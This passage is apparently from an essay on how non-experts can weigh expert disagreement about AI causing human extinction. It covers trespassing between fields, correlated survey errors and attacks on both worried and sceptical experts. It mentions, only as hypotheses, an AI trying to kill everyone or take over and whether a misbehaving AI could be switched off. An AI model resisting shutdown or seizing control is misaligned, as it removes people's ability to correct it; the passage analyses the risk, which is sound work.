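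Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has something to gain, we should trust the other more. But both sides in the AI debate have something to gain. Company leaders have mixed motives, and many safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously.

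Goldman also describes a bias that outsiders can hardly detect, in which a whole field exaggerates its evidence because it competes with other fields for money. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, gives an example of how money reaches that field. A fund created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. According to Ahmed, they regarded the money as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. These professors may have had no strong view about extinction, so the number of grant recipients is poor evidence of how many researchers believe in the danger.

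Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with training could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees astronomers repeatedly predict eclipses correctly can conclude that they know their subject, without learning any astronomy. Nobody would be alive to check a correct prediction of human extinction, and forecasters' records on other questions are only a partial substitute.

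*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, doubts that novices can reach better-justified beliefs by assessing the experts. In the case of extinction by AI, this pessimism seems largely right. Tests for assessing experts help to identify people whose views deserve little weight, such as someone with an obvious stake and no arguments, but they don't favour the worried experts over the sceptical ones.

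### Who is the relevant expert?

Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found it didn't work. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the necessary evidence or skills.

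Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because many questions draw on several fields at once. He calls these *hybridized* questions. One example is what caused the mass extinction that killed off most of the dinosaurs, which requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as mixed. A much simplified version of the question has three parts:

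chance that developers build AI powerful enough × chance that such an AI tries to kill everyone × chance that nobody stops it

If these chances were 80%, 25% and 10%, each given that the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all three would be 2%. Machine-learning researchers know most about the first step and safety researchers about the second. The third depends on the security of computer networks, the control of epidemics and how governments behave in a crisis, which neither group studies. An AI researcher, economist or superforecaster who gives a single number for extinction is therefore judging at least one step outside their expertise.

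Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing, or judging questions outside one's own field. One is that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as most of us think about astrology. Some sceptics take this view of theories about superintelligence, but Ballantyne points out that outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless. Another excuse is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the question. If it did, we would need to explain why informed people still disagree.

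The third excuse is that skills carry over between fields, which is the argument for listening to superforecasters. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But in another study, Brazilian children who could do arithmetic while selling corn in the street failed at similar problems on paper in a classroom. Skills carry over best between similar tasks. Forecasting next year's elections isn't much like forecasting human extinction by 2100, and training neural networks isn't much like predicting how governments would respond to an attack.

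Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that epistemic trespassers, who make judgements outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know when and to whom they should defer. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. This is a problem for AI risk because if safety researchers claimed extinction as their own subject, they could dismiss all their critics as trespassers, even though few people join the field unless they already think the danger deserves study.

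Every kind of expert has to judge part of the question from outside their own field. The charge of trespassing therefore doesn't favor either side, but it is a reason to ask experts narrower questions. Ballantyne counts statements of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of an expert's own field, so a virologist can say how far an engineered disease would spread without having a view on whether AI will ever design one. He also suggests that people from different fields work together and check one another's answers. Multiplying their estimates would still be risky, because experts may mean different things by "powerful enough", and the product leaves out every other route to extinction.

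### Why many opinions may count as few

The AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment drew 1,321 answers from specialists in its most general form. Goldman argues that many people's opinions carry more weight than one person's only if those people formed their opinions at least partly independently. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so once we know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing more by asking the followers.

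A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if she sometimes disagrees with the guru. Suppose she adopts 80% of his opinions, chosen without regard to whether they are true. The chance that she agrees is then 80% whether he is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and her agreement doesn't change the odds that he is right. Her agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when he is right, for instance because she checks his reasoning and sometimes finds mistakes.

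In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even a loyal follower could add evidence by choosing a good leader. If a careful programmer read twenty writers on AI and decided to trust Hinton, her choice would be some evidence about Hinton's reliability, even if she now repeated everything he said.

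Most researchers are neither followers nor fully independent, so their errors are probably correlated to some degree. If each person's error has variance s², the average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger:

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Dividing s² by this gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

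effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,321 researchers and an r of 0.05, this is

1,321 / [1 + 1,320 × 0.05] = 1,321 / 67 = about 20

With r at 0.05, the effective number could never exceed 1/r, or 20, however many more researchers answered. For the same number of respondents, an r of 0.01 would give an effective number of about 93, and an r of 0.2 would give only about 5.

The 0.05 is illustrative, because nobody can measure how errors about extinction correlate without knowing the right answer. On resolved questions, AI experts and superforecasters both tended to underestimate AI's progress, so the correlation, r, is probably above zero. It can't be close to 1, because people who made the same errors would give the same answers, and researchers' estimates differ widely.

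The calculation concerns how close the researchers' average is likely to be to the truth. If we only want to know what AI researchers think, 1,321 answers are plenty, apart from non-response. The same formula applies to sceptics, whose errors may also have a common source, such as relying on the same historical base rates.

### Dismissing the worried

Many people argue about AI risk by pointing out who believes in it. They describe those who worry as young, male and wealthy, or as members of a single subculture centred on effective altruism. Some add that fear of AI is a religion in disguise.

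The description is partly accurate. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 71% of respondents were male, 76% were white, and 82% were 34 or younger. The 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Of these, 69% were male and 75% were white, and the community's average age had continued to rise. But effective altruists are not the same group as AI safety researchers, and many of them work on other problems, such as global poverty.

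Evidence about the AI safety community is more anecdotal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes women as scarce in the field, particularly in technical jobs. It also describes the crowd at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office as mostly men and nearly all white. Fewer than about 200 people attended, so the protest is a poor guide to the whole field.

Being male doesn't explain the worry. Pew's AI experts were mostly optimistic, and about the same share of them were women as among effective altruists (26% in 2024). Among the American public, neither sex nor wealth made a clear difference to fear of extinction, and the evidence on age was mixed.

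The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most developed argument about the subculture. They trace the drive to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. These include transhumanism (the aim of radically improving humans through technology), rationalism and effective altruism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the thinking behind much of this drive is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They say that the movement's discriminatory attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalised groups, and that its talk of "safety" helps it evade accountability.

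This argument is about why people want to build AGI and whom it would serve. Concluding from it that AI won't cause extinction would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where the belief in it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene has a ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The idea was correct, even though a daydream is poor evidence about chemistry.

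A sounder argument is that some people's beliefs about AI risk are no evidence either way, because those people would have held them whether or not they were true. Such a belief has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who had good reasons to put the risk at 5% before hearing it should stay at 5%. To justify a lower estimate, a critic would have to show that people are *more* likely to worry about AI if it is safe, or offer some other evidence against the danger.

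Torres's own account suggests that belonging to the subculture isn't enough by itself to make people worried. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes two camps that share a vision of digital immortality and space colonisation. "Doomers" think AGI will probably kill everyone, while "accelerationists" think the chance is low. Eliezer Yudkowsky has belonged to both sides. Torres says he initially expected superhuman AI to go well, then became anxious about it in the early 2000s. Something other than the shared ideology must have produced the difference, although it needn't have been good evidence.

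Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. If so, many people who worry about AI got the idea, directly or indirectly, from a few writers, which is a good reason to treat their opinions as correlated. Ahmed described the AI safety community to Hendrix as tight-knit, and said she had met people who disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the people. Beliefs that people adopt to fit in are weak evidence that a claim is true.

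A survey by AE Studio allows a rough test of whether safety researchers simply follow the group. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 researchers who work on getting AI to follow human intentions. They generally didn't expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their community did. If they had copied what they took to be the group's opinion, they would have expected AGI sooner. But this result is about when AGI will arrive, and researchers might be less independent about whether it is dangerous.

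A person's choice of career is also weaker evidence than it appears. Gebru told Truthdig that more than ten years earlier, someone had argued to her that working on hostile superintelligence mattered most, even if its probability was tiny, because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Anyone who accepts this argument could devote a career to a one-in-a-million risk, so joining the field is almost no evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

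The comparison with religion concerns the structure of the belief. Torres describes a movement that expects superintelligence to bring either utopia or, by default, destruction. DAIR has pointed readers to an essay in which Torres calls longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, a "disturbing secular religion". But true claims can have this structure too. An astronomer who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would also sound like a prophet of doom, but we could test the warning by checking the asteroid's orbit.

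The comparison with religious faith would matter more if worried people held their belief whatever happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, some of the concerned participants did lower their estimates, but seldom because of the other side's arguments. It is fair to suspect that many worried people are hard to argue out of their belief, though the sceptics barely changed their estimates either.

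### Dismissing the sceptics

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk make their own versions of these arguments, accusing sceptics of protecting their income or of never having studied the case for danger.

The charge of self-interest clearly fits some people. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million to promote the industry's views. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Someone with a fortune in AI would probably say this whether or not the danger was real, so his saying it should hardly change our estimate of the danger in either direction. Likewise, the fact that worried people share a subculture doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

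The charge is much weaker against other sceptics. Superforecasters gain nothing obvious from AI's success, and AI researchers in industry gave the same median estimate as those in universities. Sceptics may also believe what they would like to be true. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated their agreement that we could always switch off a badly behaved AI on a five-point scale. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. Enthusiasm may have made the first group complacent, but people who think an off switch will work also have less reason to wait. Similarly, opposition to AGI may have made the second group more pessimistic, but people who doubt an off switch will work also have more reason to oppose building it.

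A researcher who has never encountered the arguments that AI is dangerous would be equally unconcerned whether those arguments were good or bad, so their lack of concern is not evidence of the arguments' quality either way. Their lack of concern could still reflect other knowledge, such as how often AI systems fail at simple tasks outside the laboratory.

It is also hard to tell who is uninformed. In Field's survey, 43% of the experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the machine-learning term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains an ordinary model does roughly this. If experts can be unfamiliar with the name of something they do at work, some of those who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have understood the idea. The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject cannot be called uninformed.

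### What a narrow group may overlook

A group of people with similar backgrounds may also miss things that others would notice, even if everyone in the group reasons well. This doesn't mean that their beliefs are baseless. Goldman notes that a field that excludes some viewpoints may fail to collect relevant evidence or to see why it matters.

Seth Lazar and colleagues made a version of this criticism when they called for more influence for groups underrepresented among the extinction statement's signatories. They wrote that many people in those groups had long warned about AI's dangers to society but had received less attention. Lazar later helped organise a meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability in AI, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, observed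 that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have important knowledge.

In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes, the main complaints were that the community was too insular and relied too much on theoretical arguments, according to Transformer.

Much of what the community overlooks may have little to do with extinction. Transformer mentions women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who review traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Both groups know things about AI's present harms that a safety researcher in San Francisco may not. Listening to them could change which problems the community prioritizes, but a content moderator has no special insight into whether a superintelligence would try to take over.

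Other outsiders could improve the estimate of extinction itself, especially the last step, where somebody has to stop the AI. They include people who run power grids, respond to epidemics or defend computer networks. The formula for correlated errors shows how much they might add. With an r of 0.05, doubling the number of AI researchers from 1,321 to 2,642 would raise their effective number only from 19.7 to 19.9. Suppose we instead asked 50 people from unrelated professions, who were individually just as accurate and whose errors correlated at 0.05 with one another but not at all with the researchers'. They would add

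50 / [1 + 49 × 0.05] = about 14

independent opinions, if we gave the two groups suitable weights. The benefit would shrink if the newcomers prepared by reading the same few books as everyone else.

Their answers could raise or lower the estimate. An emergency planner might know of defences that AI researchers have never considered, while a network engineer might know how easily existing defences fail.
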